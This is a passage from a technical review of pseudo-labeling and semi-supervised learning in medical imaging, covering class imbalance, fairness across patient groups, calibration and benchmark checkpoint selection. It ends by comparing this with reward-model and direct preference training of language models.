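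Distribution alignment multiplies each class's predicted probability by the ratio of a target frequency to the model's average prediction for that class, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The target usually comes from the labeled set. If 5% of labeled cases are rare but the model's average prediction for the rare class is 2%, a case with a rare-class probability of 0.30 moves to 0.525, and its pseudo-label changes from common to rare. This helps if the model is overlooking rare cases, but it creates false rare pseudo-labels if only 2% of cases at the new hospital are rare.

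In a study of chest X-rays, alignment determined whether semi-supervised learning helped or harmed. *Distribution-Aware Multi-Label FixMatch for Semi-Supervised Learning on CheXpert* (Ihler, Kuhnke and colleagues) used 5,000 labeled X-rays and 120,000 unlabeled ones from the same collection. Software had extracted the labels from patient files, which often omit conditions the patient doesn't have. In one labeled set, 813 X-rays had a positive label for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and only 16 had a negative one. The unlabeled images included a larger share of negatives, so the mix of cases differed even though the hospital was the same.

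The team adapted FixMatch to X-rays that can show several conditions. Without alignment, only about 40% of the pseudo-labels were correct, and the model did worse than the baseline trained only on labeled data. With alignment, pseudo-label accuracy rose above 90% for part of training, and the final AUC was 0.800, compared with 0.779 for the baseline. The gain is modest, given a standard deviation of about 0.02 over five labeled sets, but a second group of settings produced a similar gain.

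The study's version of alignment divides each prediction by the model's average for that condition, rather than relying on the labeled frequencies, which would have been badly misleading here. This could cause trouble with a disease that is truly rare. If the average probability is 0.02, an X-ray with a probability of 0.02 gets an aligned score of 1, which is enough for a positive pseudo-label. None of the five conditions was rare in the labeled data, so the experiment doesn't test this case.

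Reweighting gives rare labels more influence on training. Wang and Li calculate their frequency weights from the unlabeled scans, so the weights can adapt to a new hospital. But the label frequencies come from the model's own predictions, and for a very rare disease the weights could amplify false alarms. Equal class weights could do the same on ordinary tissue slides.

All of these assumptions are safer for organs than for diseases, because nearly every patient has a liver and two adrenal glands. Rahman and colleagues make direct use of this. If the pseudo-labels for a scan contain less than a quarter of an organ's usual volume, their method treats the organ as missed. It then replaces the label "background" with "background or this organ" and uses the loss

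−log(p_background + p_organ)

which no longer pushes the organ's score down. It doesn't tell the network that the organ is present, either. That decision is left to the expert labels and to scans in which the teacher found the organ.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods no longer score zero on the small organs of AMOS. The table gives Dice scores with 5% of the training scans labeled, except in the first row.

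| Method | All 15 organs | Esophagus | Right adrenal | Left adrenal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training scans labeled | 76.5 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 58.1 |
| Cross pseudo supervision | 41.1 | 25.4 | 25.5 | 6.2 |
| Wang and Li, combined weights | 49.5 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| Masked images (2025) | 56.1 | 52.9 | 32.9 | 23.4 |
| DCA (2026) | 69.9 | 63.6 | 55.8 | 48.5 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 75.9 | 75.6 | 67.9 | 66.0 |

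In *Boosting Semi-Supervised Medical Image Segmentation via Masked Image Consistency and Discrepancy Learning*, Zhou, Zhang and Li (2025) hide parts of each scan and train one network to match the labels that another produces. Their method's average score was almost seven points higher than that of Wang and Li's method, but its score on the left adrenal gland was lower. DCA assigns large, medium and small organs to separate parts of the network.

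The newest method's average score nearly matches that of a model trained on fully labeled data, but the unlabeled scans account for only part of that result. On Synapse, where the team reports a baseline trained only on the labeled scans, the full method raised the average from 74.2 to 77.1 and the score on the four difficult organs from 63.1 to 65.9. The baseline already had most of the full method's lead over the older methods.

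The method also scored only 54.3 on the AMOS bladder, compared with 72.7 for DCA, a weakness that fits its assumption about anatomy. The bladder pseudo-labels had failed a quality check, so the method discarded them and treated the bladder as missed in every scan. The network could then predict a bladder almost anywhere without a penalty from the unlabeled scans.

### Rare findings on chest X-rays

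Rare classes are difficult even when nearly all the training images have labels. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to recognize 30 findings after training on 142,928 chest X-rays from a Spanish collection. The training labels came from radiologists' reports, so the competition did not test pseudo-labeling. Similar errors were still possible because the organizers counted any finding without a positive label as absent.

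The competition's main measure was average precision, which is 1 when a model ranks every true case above all the others. The runner-up scored 0.736 on findings present in more than 10% of images, 0.489 on those in 1% to 10%, 0.455 on those in 0.1% to 1%, and 0.328 on the rarest. The lowest-ranked team scored 0.568 on common findings and 0.038 on the rarest. Part of this decline comes from the measure itself, because even random guesses score higher when a finding is common.

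The winner was the exception, scoring 0.826 on the rarest findings. It scored a perfect 1.000 on hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around the lung), while the runner-up scored 0.013. The teams' scores are what we would expect if the test set had only one positive image, because average precision would then be 1 divided by that image's rank. If so, a model could gain or lose almost the entire score for this finding on one patient.

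In a second task, on findings without training labels, the case mix differed widely between test sets. Scoliosis appeared in 80.3% of the 305 Spanish images but only 35.4% of the 79 images from the NIH. A method that aligned its predictions to the Spanish frequencies would predict about 63 cases of scoliosis among the NIH images, but only 28 had it. The organizers had selected images for these findings, so the percentages don't reflect ordinary practice at either center.

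### What a change of hospital adds

Erosion can occur without a change of hospital, but a shift to unfamiliar images could speed it up, because the teacher is likely to miss more rare cases. In the earlier example, suppose a new scanner halves both the share of rare cases that pass the threshold, to 10%, and the share of those labeled correctly, to 30%. Only 15 of 8,600 pseudo-labels, or less than 0.2%, would then be for the rare class. The tissue model that collapsed at hospital 5 had a similarly poor start, since it labeled 85% of patches normal before it adapted.

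A shift between data sources also makes erosion harder to recognize. When all the images come from one source, a developer can compare the predictions with the class frequencies in a representative labeled set. If 5% of labeled cases have a disease and the model finds it in only 1% of the unlabeled ones, the model is probably missing cases. If the unlabeled images come from another hospital, 1% might be correct.

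None of these studies compares unlabeled images from the same hospital with images from another while holding class frequencies equal, so the size of the effect added by changing hospitals is unknown. A hospital could check for erosion by labeling some of its own images, but a small random sample would contain too few cases of a rare disease to be of much use. At a frequency of 1%, 300 images would contain about three cases.

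## Patient populations: who gains and who loses

Self-training can work poorly for particular groups of patients, just as it can for rare diseases. If a model makes more mistakes on women than on men, its pseudo-labels for women will be less accurate, and a student model trained on them may widen the gap. The original COVID-19 experiments couldn't test this because the Chinese and Costa Rican patients appeared only among the unlabeled images. The most developed account of the problem comes from outside medicine, and the evidence from medical images is incomplete and mixed.

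### The benefit ratio

Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, argue that semi-supervised learning helps most where the labeled-only model is already accurate, and can harm groups for which it is not. They analyze a single teacher and student. Each group gains from having more examples and loses from wrong pseudo-labels. By comparing upper limits on the error with and without the unlabeled data, they estimate a group's net benefit as

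benefit ≈ 1 − E / (√(c/n) − √(c/N))

where E is the share of wrong labels in the group's training data, n is its number of labeled examples and N is its total number of examples. The constant c depends on how certain the limits should be, and is about 8.8 for 95% certainty. With 100 labeled and 9,900 unlabeled examples, the denominator is about 0.27. A group with 10% wrong labels then has a benefit of 0.62, and a group with 40% wrong labels has one of −0.50.

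These numbers come from upper limits, so a hospital could not rely on 27% as a safe error rate. Zhu and colleagues also call a single round of pseudo-labeling a worst case because repeated relabeling may improve the labels, although frequent relabeling went badly on Camelyon17.

To measure what actually happens to each group, they define the benefit ratio:

benefit ratio = (semi-supervised accuracy − labeled-only accuracy) / (fully labeled accuracy − labeled-only accuracy)

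The fully labeled accuracy comes from a model that had correct labels for every example. A ratio of 1 means that the unlabeled data helped as much as real labels would have, and a negative ratio means that it did harm. Here is an invented example with two groups:

| Group | Labeled-only | Semi-supervised | Fully labeled | Benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 91% | 93% | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| B | 60% | 58% | 80% | −2/20 = −0.10 |

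If group A makes up 80% of the patients, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 84.4%, which makes the method look successful even though the accuracy gap between the groups has grown from 25 points to 33.

The gap between two groups can shrink even when the lower-scoring group has the lower benefit ratio. If group B had risen to 70%, its ratio would have been 0.5, still below group A's, but the gap would have shrunk to 21 points. "The rich get richer" can therefore describe a method that brings the groups closer together.

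The experiments by Zhu and colleagues used general photographs and text, not clinical images. With MixMatch and 25 labels per class on CIFAR-10, accuracy on automobiles started high and kept improving, while accuracy on dogs stayed low. When half the classes had only 12 labels each, accuracy on dogs fell. The team also trained models to recognize 20 broad categories and measured accuracy on the 100 narrower ones inside them. Narrow categories with higher baseline accuracy tended to benefit more from semi-supervised training, and accuracy on some narrow categories fell. This test is closer to hospital practice, where a diagnosis covers patient groups that aren't labeled separately.

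### Retinal images and chest X-rays

No medical imaging study appears to have added pseudo-labels to an otherwise unchanged model and reported accuracy for each patient group before and after. *FairDomain* (Tian, Wen and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It used two kinds of retinal image from the same patients at a Harvard eye hospital, so the patient mix was identical and only the imaging changed. The models learned from labeled images of the first kind, then had to outline the cup and rim of the optic nerve head on the second kind. Doctors use the size of the cup to assess glaucoma.

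CBST, one of the methods, is a form of self-training that sets a separate confidence threshold for each class. DAFormer also uses pseudo-labels. The table gives Dice scores by race.

| Structure and method | Asian | Black | White | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, no adaptation | 70.3 | 73.1 | 69.4 | 3.7 |
| Cup, CBST | 77.3 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 2.1 |
| Rim, no adaptation | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.9 | 2.7 |
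| Rim, CBST | 65.0 | 65.0 | 71.9 | 6.9 |
| Rim, DAFormer | 33.4 | 34.5 | 32.9 | 1.6 |

CBST improved the outlines for every group, but the racial gap narrowed for the cup and widened for the rim. White patients gained the most on both, although they started with the lowest score on the cup and the highest on the rim. They made up 76% of the dataset, so a group's size may matter more here than its starting score. DAFormer had the smallest gap on the rim only because it did badly for every group.

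The gap between men and women shrank with CBST on both structures, while the gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients grew. It is unclear which of the latter two groups scored higher, because the paper may have swapped their columns. The scores listed for Hispanic patients nearly match the overall scores, although fewer than 4% of the patients were Hispanic.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the pseudo-labels, because the unadapted baseline was a network called TransUNet and the adaptation methods may have used different networks. Estimates for the smaller groups are also less certain. If a test includes 40 patients from a group and the model is right for 80% of them, the standard error is about six points, so a loss of five points could easily go unnoticed. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) proposes using unlabeled records to estimate such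 gaps more precisely without labeling more patients.

*Analysing the effectiveness of a generative model for semi-supervised medical image segmentation* (2022) has a cleaner comparison, but its semi-supervised method doesn't use pseudo-labels. Rosnati, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues trained one version of a network to outline the lungs using 350 labeled chest X-rays. They trained a second version on the same X-rays plus 108,000 unlabeled ones, using a separate network that tried to tell its outlines from the experts'. On X-rays from a collection that neither version had trained on, the labeled-only version had a Dice score of 96.5 for both sexes, while the semi-supervised version scored 74.8 for men and 44.1 for women.

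Rosnati and colleagues attribute the disparity to overfitting on the labeled images. But women made up 51% of the labeled patients, so a shortage of labeled women can't be the reason. The effect also depended on the network. In the same comparison with a U-Net, a much smaller network, the gap was about two points with or without the unlabeled images.

They tested the makeup of the unlabeled data separately, with a third method that learns to generate X-rays together with their outlines. Removing all women from the unlabeled set lowered the score for women by about two points on two of the three test collections. Removing them from the labeled set lowered their score by 3.4 points on the collection the labels came from and did not lower it on the other two.

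### Foundation models and errors in one group's labels

Several studies have found large disparities in chest X-ray foundation models. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined an existing model pretrained on more than 800,000 X-rays from India and the United States. They trained small classifiers on its features and measured the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Compared with the average over all groups, this score was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women on the label "no finding" and 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They had adjusted the test sets for race, age and how common each disease was, so those differences don't explain the gaps.

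In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. CheXzero matched radiologists in overall accuracy, but its rate of missed disease varied more between patient groups than theirs did. It was more likely to wrongly classify women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 as healthy. In a Spanish dataset, its miss rates for men and women differed by more than five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings.

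Neither study shows whether pseudo-labels widen gaps between patient populations, because neither team compared a model before and after self-training. The model that Glocker and colleagues examined learned from labels that software had extracted from radiology reports, and CheXzero used no disease labels.

Experiments with deliberately wrong labels suggest how self-training could cause such gaps. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023), researchers relabeled some diseased patients in one group as healthy. Accuracy for that group fell faster in datasets where a network could easily tell the groups apart. A plausible reason is that the network can then learn to miss disease only in that group, instead of making the same error across all patients. A teacher model that often misses disease in women would produce the same kind of wrong labels,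 and the sexes are easy to tell apart on chest X-rays. Yang and colleagues predicted patients' sex from CheXzero's features with an AUC of 0.92.

Biased labels can do further damage when developers use them to set the model's decision threshold. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) tested this on breast density classification by simulating labeling errors in mammograms from one manufacturer's machines, which had produced most of the images. The model found 89.8% of the positive cases in that group when the threshold was chosen on correct labels, but 51.8% when it was chosen on labels with the same errors as the training data. A hospital should therefore set its thresholds on expert labels, even if it trains on pseudo-labels.

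### Undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease

The most detailed medical figures on pseudo-label errors by ethnic group come from health records, not images. Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease*, used the records of 97,403 patients at UCLA Health, of whom 4,250 had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. The others might be healthy or undiagnosed, so the team treated them as unlabeled:

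1. A first model learns to separate diagnosed patients from everyone else. Patients who score lower than every diagnosed patient become negative examples.
2. A second model scores the remaining patients. Using separate cutoffs for each ethnic group, the team adds positive pseudo-labels until the group's share of positives matches an outside estimate of how common the disease is. It also adds more negatives.
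3. A final model trains on the diagnoses and the pseudo-labels.
4. The team chooses a decision threshold for each group so that the share of patients predicted to have the disease matches the share with a diagnosis or other evidence of it.

That other evidence consisted of related diagnosis codes and medications, which also served as the standard for judging errors. All figures in the table are percentages.

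| | White | Black | Hispanic | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside estimate of how common the disease is | 10.0 | 18.6 | 14.0 | 7.4 |
| Cases that the pseudo-labels found | 83.8 | 92.3 | 89.0 | 67.4 |
| Positive pseudo-labels that were wrong | 4.1 | 6.1 | 7.6 | 0.8 |
| Cases found by a supervised model | 45 | 51 | 52 | 39 |
| Cases found by the final model | 80 | 81 | 77 | 77 |

The pseudo-labels missed about a third of the East Asian cases because the outside estimate of the disease's prevalence in that group was too low. The estimate was 7.4%, but by the study's own standard, 19.4% of East Asian patients in the training data had the disease. A group-specific rule can therefore create a disparity if its assumption about the group is wrong, just as distribution alignment can if its target frequency is wrong.

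The final model still found far more cases in every group, and East Asian patients, who had the lowest baseline, gained the most. This is the opposite of the pattern Zhu and colleagues describe. The gap between groups also fell from 13 points to 4, but the thresholds seem to account for most of that narrowing. When the team gave the supervised model group-specific thresholds too, it found between 57% and 62% of cases, a range of five points. The pseudo-labels raised the share found in every group by roughly another 20 points and left the gap about the same.

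These gains may be smaller than they look, because four of the model's twenty most important predictors overlapped with the codes that the team used to judge it. Genetic risk scores provided a more independent check. Among White, Hispanic and East Asian patients, those the model flagged had higher scores than those it did not, but among Black patients, those it flagged had slightly lower scores. Tran and colleagues note that the scores come from studies of Europeans and may not work well for other groups.

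### Balancing the groups

Zhu and colleagues tried to reduce the disparities by balancing the data. They trained models to detect toxic online comments and calculated benefit ratios for eight groups, defined by which of four racial identities a comment mentioned and whether it was toxic. With 400 labels and unbalanced data, three groups had negative ratios. After the labeled and unlabeled comments were balanced, those three ratios were no longer negative, but the ratio for non-toxic comments that mentioned white people fell from 0.29 to −0.07. Adding 400 more labels raised it to 0.20 and left no group with a negative ratio.

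In *Fairness Without Labels*, Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) used a method they call pseudo-balancing. They started with a model that classified faces as male or female and, on a mostly East Asian test set, was right for 97.9% of men but only 48.6% of women. The model labeled a racially balanced set of unlabeled photographs, and after each round the team kept equal numbers of "male" and "female" pseudo-labels. The table gives accuracy with a confidence threshold of 0.9.

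| Unlabeled photographs | Balanced pseudo-labels | Men | Women | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 97.9% | 48.6% | 73.3% |
| All races, both sexes | No | 97.4% | 54.1% | 75.7% |
| All races, both sexes | Yes | 82.4% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| East Asian women only | No | 88.0% | 74.6% | 81.3% |
| East Asian women only | Yes | 90.3% | 44.1% | 71.6% |

With the diverse photographs, pseudo-balancing cut the gap from 43 points to 5, although men lost 15 points. With photographs of East Asian women only, it made the model worse for women than it was at the start. Every "male" pseudo-label in that set is wrong, and balancing makes these errors half of the training data.

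Other work also suggests that unlabeled data can reduce disparities. *Leveraging Semi-Supervised Learning for Fairness using Neural Networks* (2019) reports that pseudo-labels improved accuracy and fairness compared with methods that used only labeled data. In *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, self-supervised pretraining without pseudo-labels made a skin-disease model's accuracy more even across patient groups.

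Balancing may be easier in a hospital than in the face experiment, where the groups were also the classes the model had to predict. Hospitals usually record a patient's age and sex, so they can choose equal numbers of unlabeled scans from men and women without guessing. But they should not force the two groups to have equal shares of positive diagnoses, because many diseases are more common in one sex. In the UCLA records, 65% of patients with an Alzheimer's diagnosis were women.

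## What the imaging cases have in common

In the clearest cases of harm, a model was probably making the same mistake on many unlabeled images, and training reinforced it. The table compares the cases. Changes are relative to the labeled-only baseline, except for Tent and CBST, where they are relative to an unadapted model. An in-house test uses labeled images from the same source as the labeled training set.

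| Case | What differed | How the model labeled images | Change | Would an in-house test show the harm? | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays, MixMatch | Source of the unlabeled images, which had no positives | Sharpened predictions, refreshed at every update | −3 to −36 points; +4 with matched images | Yes | Distance filters, partly |
| Tissue, Pseudo-Label and FixMatch | Hospital and share of tumor | Confident predictions, refreshed at every update | −14 and −11 points | No, in-house accuracy rose slightly | Fixed pseudo-labels or self-supervised pretraining |
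| Tissue, Tent | Hospital | No explicit labels; more certainty after every batch | Balanced accuracy from 64% to 50% | No, the harm starts during use | Equal class weights |
| Heart MRI, BCP | Scanner manufacturer | Slowly changing teacher | Dice +8 for one manufacturer, −1 to −3 for three | Not reported | Separate decoders |
| Heart ultrasound, three methods | Patients, views and test country | Predictions refreshed at every update | Britain +0.5 to +2.3 points; France −1.4 to +1.7 | Unclear | Fix-A-Step |
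| Small organs, cross pseudo supervision | No deliberate shift | Two networks labeling for each other | Dice of 0 on three organs; no matching baseline | Only with a score for each organ | Class weights |
| Chest X-rays, FixMatch | Share of negative labels | Confident predictions, refreshed at every update | Below the baseline; above it with alignment | Not reported | Distribution alignment |
| Retinal images, CBST | Type of image | Confident predictions, with a threshold for each class | Dice up for every racial group, but a wider gap on the rim | Only with scores by group on the new images | No remedy tested |

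Some of these comparisons are weaker than others. The heart MRI baseline used a different network, the retinal baseline may have done so too, and the small-organ study had no labeled-only baseline. The COVID-19 and tissue results are the best evidence that unlabeled images can do serious harm.

### Four recurring conditions and their exceptions

Wrong pseudo-labels do more damage when many examples share the same error. If a teacher mislabels 10% of images at random, the errors partly cancel out. If that 10% consists of tumor patches with one hospital's staining, the student can learn to call all such patches normal. But a shared error doesn't always outweigh the correct labels. In the UCLA health records, the pseudo-labels missed about a third of East Asian patients with Alzheimer's disease, yet the final model improved most for that group.

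Refreshing the pseudo-labels during training can lock in early mistakes. This may explain why FixMatch failed on the tissue slides while Noisy Student, with its fixed labels, succeeded. MixMatch is the main exception. It refreshes its labels at every update, but Huang and colleagues found it the most reliable of the 13 methods they compared, with a median gain of 4.7 points across four datasets. FixMatch also did well when Sagawa and colleagues used it to adapt a model from photographs to sketches, so refreshing isn't always harmful, even under a large shift in the data.

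Skewed class frequencies also recur, but Noisy Student improved with unlabeled tissue that was about 95% normal. Tent collapsed on patches that were half tumor, but its predictions were skewed before it adapted, when the model classified 85% of the patches as normal.

Several of the methods that failed used confidence to select pseudo-labels. Confidence filters also did not fix the COVID-19 models. But FixMatch uses a confidence threshold too, and it beat the baseline on British heart scans.

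A weak starting model doesn't seem to explain the failures better than these conditions do. The tissue model that collapsed had a balanced accuracy of only 64% at the new hospital. But Li and Qin (2026), in *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results*, started from a network with a Dice score of 55.7 after training on six labeled pancreas scans, and their method raised the score to 81.1 using 56 unlabeled scans from the same collection. A network trained on so few labels probably makes different mistakes on different scans, while a model applied to images with an unfamiliar stain or from an unfamiliar scanner may keep making the same mistake.

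### Why a confident model can be wrong

A confidence threshold works as intended only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right:

P(prediction is correct | confidence = c) = c

If 10,000 images pass a confidence threshold of 0.95 and the model is calibrated, at most about 500 of their pseudo-labels should be wrong. If the model is right on only 70% of them, 3,000 are wrong, and the threshold can't filter them out. A model that is well calibrated at one hospital may be poorly calibrated at another, because the features it relies on may not predict the disease there.

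Li and Qin explain how self-training can make calibration worse. Many methods turn a prediction into a sharp pseudo-label, which gives one class a probability of 1 and all others 0. The loss is then −log p, where p is the model's probability for that class. Its slope with respect to the class's raw score z is

∂(−log p) / ∂z = p − 1

The slope is negative whenever p is below 1, so each update raises the score. The loss falls from 0.051 at a prediction of 0.95 to 0.010 at 0.99, and reaches zero only at complete certainty. The formula is the same whether the pseudo-label is right or wrong, so in the limit the model becomes fully confident in its mistakes, and a confidence threshold can no longer separate them from correct answers. This limit assumes that the pseudo-label stays the same and that training on the expert labels and other images doesn't counteract these updates.

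Softer targets slow this process but don't necessarily stop it. With the sharpening used in the COVID-19 study, a prediction of 0.60 becomes a target of 0.84. If the model matched that target and then sharpened its new prediction, the next target would be 0.998. The model would be nearly certain after two rounds without any new evidence about the patient.

To address this problem, Li and Qin check for disagreement as well as confidence. Their network has two decoders, each with a slowly changing copy. Suppose one decoder and its copy give a voxel a 0.99 probability of being pancreas, and the other pair gives it 0.75. The average of 0.87 passes their confidence threshold of 0.85. But the two decoders differ by 0.24 on "pancreas" and 0.24 on "background," a total of 0.48. The highest limit Li and Qin tried was 0.10, so the method doesn't use the voxel as a pseudo-label.

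The disagreement check helped only a little. Averaged over three datasets and two label counts, the full method had a Dice score of 86.2, compared with 85.7 without the disagreement check and 85.2 without the confidence check, so confidence was evidently still useful on these scans. The decoders share an encoder and learn from the same expert labels, so they could agree on a mistake. Li and Qin did not test the method at an unfamiliar hospital.

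### Choosing a checkpoint on the test set

Researchers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and choose one to report. They should use a separate validation set to choose, but several popular benchmarks don't provide one. Li and Qin criticize studies that instead pick the checkpoint with the best score on the test set. Later studies do the same to stay competitive.

Picking the checkpoint with the best test score inflates the reported result even when the checkpoints are equally good. If 20 checkpoints have a true Dice score of 81, and chance moves each measured score by about half a point, the best of them will typically score almost 82. A hospital can't pick a checkpoint this way, because it has no correct outlines for its future patients.

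Results for both the best and the final checkpoint are available for two methods. Li and Qin's figures are medians of five runs.

| Scans | Labeled scans | TraCoCo, final | TraCoCo, best | Li and Qin, final | Li and Qin, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left atrium | 8 | 89.29 | 89.86 | 90.28 | 90.73 |
| Left atrium | 16 | 90.94 | 91.51 | 90.83 | 91.44 |
| Pancreas | 6 | 79.22 | – | 81.08 | 82.22 |
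| Pancreas | 12 | 81.80 | 83.36 | 83.44 | 83.94 |

The gaps run from about half a point to 1.6 points, which is tiny compared with the losses on the COVID-19 X-rays but enough to change which method appears to win. With 12 labeled pancreas scans, a competing method called CC-Net had a reported best score of 83.89. Li and Qin's method scores above that with its best checkpoint but below it with its final one.

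Reporting a single run can have the same effect. On brain tumors with 25 labeled scans, Li and Qin's best run scored 86.52, higher than TraCoCo's 85.71, but their median run scored 85.27. Li and Qin are now retesting more than 25 methods under one protocol with repeated runs.

Choosing the best checkpoint could also hide a collapse completely. If a model improves for most of its training and then starts giving every image the same answer, its best checkpoint comes from before the failure, so the published score wouldn't show that the final model was useless.

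### What small validation sets can detect

Even a proper validation set can be unrealistic. Huang and colleagues point to an earlier benchmark that used 23,640 labeled images to choose settings for models trained on only 80 or 400. A hospital with that many labels would use most of them for training. In their own comparison, the validation set was never larger than the labeled training set, and the classes kept their natural frequencies.

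Under these conditions, tuning still improved every method. The earlier benchmark had ranked FixMatch and its variant FlexMatch well above MixMatch, but here MixMatch came first. FixMatch lost 4.5 points on one dataset. Mean Teacher and Pseudo-Label lost a median of 1.6 and 2.3 points, respectively.

Poor settings alone could make semi-supervised training worse than using only the labeled images. On retinal photographs, the best labeled-only model had a balanced accuracy of 71.5%, and a tuned MixMatch reached 77.1%. With settings borrowed from the kidney-cell dataset, MixMatch scored 61.8%, even though it could also train on the 600 labeled images otherwise reserved for validation. With settings from CIFAR-10, training failed completely. Some of the harm that researchers attribute to mismatched data may therefore come from settings that don't suit the data.

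A small validation set can reveal only large losses in performance. The retinal set included 60 images with glaucoma. If a model finds 70% of such cases, the standard error is about six points for that percentage and about three for balanced accuracy. A hospital would probably notice a loss of ten points but not a loss of two.

The validation images also have to come from the same sources as the test images. Huang and colleagues met this condition, and they did not specifically study large differences between labeled and unlabeled data. In the tissue experiments, choosing settings on labeled patches from hospital 4 did not prevent the losses at hospital 5. A few hundred labeled images from hospital 5 could have revealed the largest losses.

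### Whether unlabeled images can help at all

Castro and colleagues expect unlabeled images to help when the disease causes the image, but not when the image causes the label, as in segmentation. To tell the two apart, they suggest asking whether editing the image before it was labeled would have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a mole wouldn't change the biopsy result, but it could change a dermatologist's judgment that the mole looks "suspicious."

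When the disease causes the image, the distribution of all images is a mixture:

P(image) = P(healthy) × P(image | healthy) + P(diseased) × P(image | diseased)

Unlabeled images can help a model find the two parts of this mixture. Castro and colleagues assume that when the image causes the label, as in segmentation, the distribution of images carries no information about how to label them. They therefore see "very little hope" of a fundamental benefit from unlabeled images in segmentation.

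The large gains in segmentation seem to contradict this prediction. With about a tenth of the scans labeled, Li and Qin's method beat its labeled-only baseline by 14.1 points on the left atrium, 25.4 on the pancreas and 9.0 on brain tumors. With twice as many labels, the gains shrank to 8.5, 17.8 and 6.5. This pattern fits Castro and colleagues' caveat that unlabeled scans may make an imperfect model more stable. The small-organ results also fit it, because unlabeled scans added only about three points when the labeled-only network was much stronger.

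The distinction between the two kinds of task is also unclear. Castro and colleagues ask whether an expert's diagnosis that nearly always matches the biopsy could count as a proxy for the disease. An accurate outline of a liver might likewise be a proxy for the organ, which does cause the image.

The direction of cause and effect does not predict which of the cases went well. COVID-19 changes how the lungs look, so unlabeled X-rays should have been able to help, but the foreign ones did harm. Pathologists outlined the tumors on the tissue slides by eye, so unlabeled images were unlikely to help with that task, but self-supervised pretraining raised accuracy by nine points. Castro and colleagues' argument is about whether the images contain useful information, and it doesn't guarantee that a given method will find it. They also warn that unequal proportions of healthy and sick patients in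 the labeled and unlabeled sets can make a model worse. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* still calls it a major challenge to explain how unlabeled data improve segmentation.

Castro and colleagues recommend training on distorted copies of labeled images for both kinds of task, because each copy comes with a label. On the tissue slides, such distortions improved the labeled-only model, and no method that added unlabeled patches improved it further by as much.

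### Limits of the evidence

Nearly all of these cases are benchmark experiments. None documents a patient harmed by a semi-supervised model, or a hospital that withdrew one after installing it. The experiments show that the failures can happen, but not how often they happen in practice. Researchers created some of the worst conditions on purpose, as with the Costa Rican X-rays. Clinical use could bring other problems, and Li and Qin warn against treating stable results on public datasets as evidence that a model is ready for patients.

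Failures are probably underrepresented in the literature. Calderon-Ramirez and colleagues call the effect of mismatched data in medical imaging "under-reported," and researchers who introduce a new method have little reason to publish a dataset on which it failed. Studies comparing existing methods report less favorable results. Sagawa and colleagues tested such methods on eight datasets, including satellite images, molecules and text, and found clear successes on only two. But researchers who propose a remedy, such as a filter, have a reason to choose conditions in which the standard method fails badly.

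## How preference training resembles pseudo-labeling, and where it differs

In the imaging studies, a model took over most of the labeling from a few experts. Developers of language models do something similar when they fit a reward model to human comparisons and use it to score responses that no person has read. But the language model being trained writes the responses that the reward model scores, so a scoring error can change what the language model produces.

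### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference training usually starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. It writes two responses to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives any response a single score, to many such choices. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, give the standard Bradley-Terry formula, which converts scores into the probability of a choice:

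P(y₊ preferred to y₋) = exp(r(x, y₊)) / [exp(r(x, y₊)) + exp(r(x, y₋))]

Here x is the prompt, y₊ is the response the person chose, y₋ is the other response, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. If y₊ scores 2 and y₋ scores 1, the probability P that the person chooses y₊ is 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Training lowers −log P, the same cross-entropy loss that image classifiers use, so the reward model learns to give high probability to the choices people made.

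The language model then trains by reinforcement learning. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The goal is to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β × D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the language model now gives to response y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this training. The average covers many prompts and the responses that the current model writes to them. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over those responses. It is zero if the model hasn't changed, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes change.

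The ideal solution has a simple form, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use in their experiments:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to." The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with its score. If one response scores one point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

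### Direct preference optimization and AI feedback

Direct preference optimization uses this solution to avoid training a separate reward model. Solving it for the score gives β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(y₊ preferred to y₋) = 1 / (1 + exp(s₋ − s₊)), with s = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

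where s₊ and s₋ are the values of s for the two responses. Developers can then train the language model on the comparisons directly. If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other, P is 0.8. When people made all the comparisons, this method involves no pseudo-labels.

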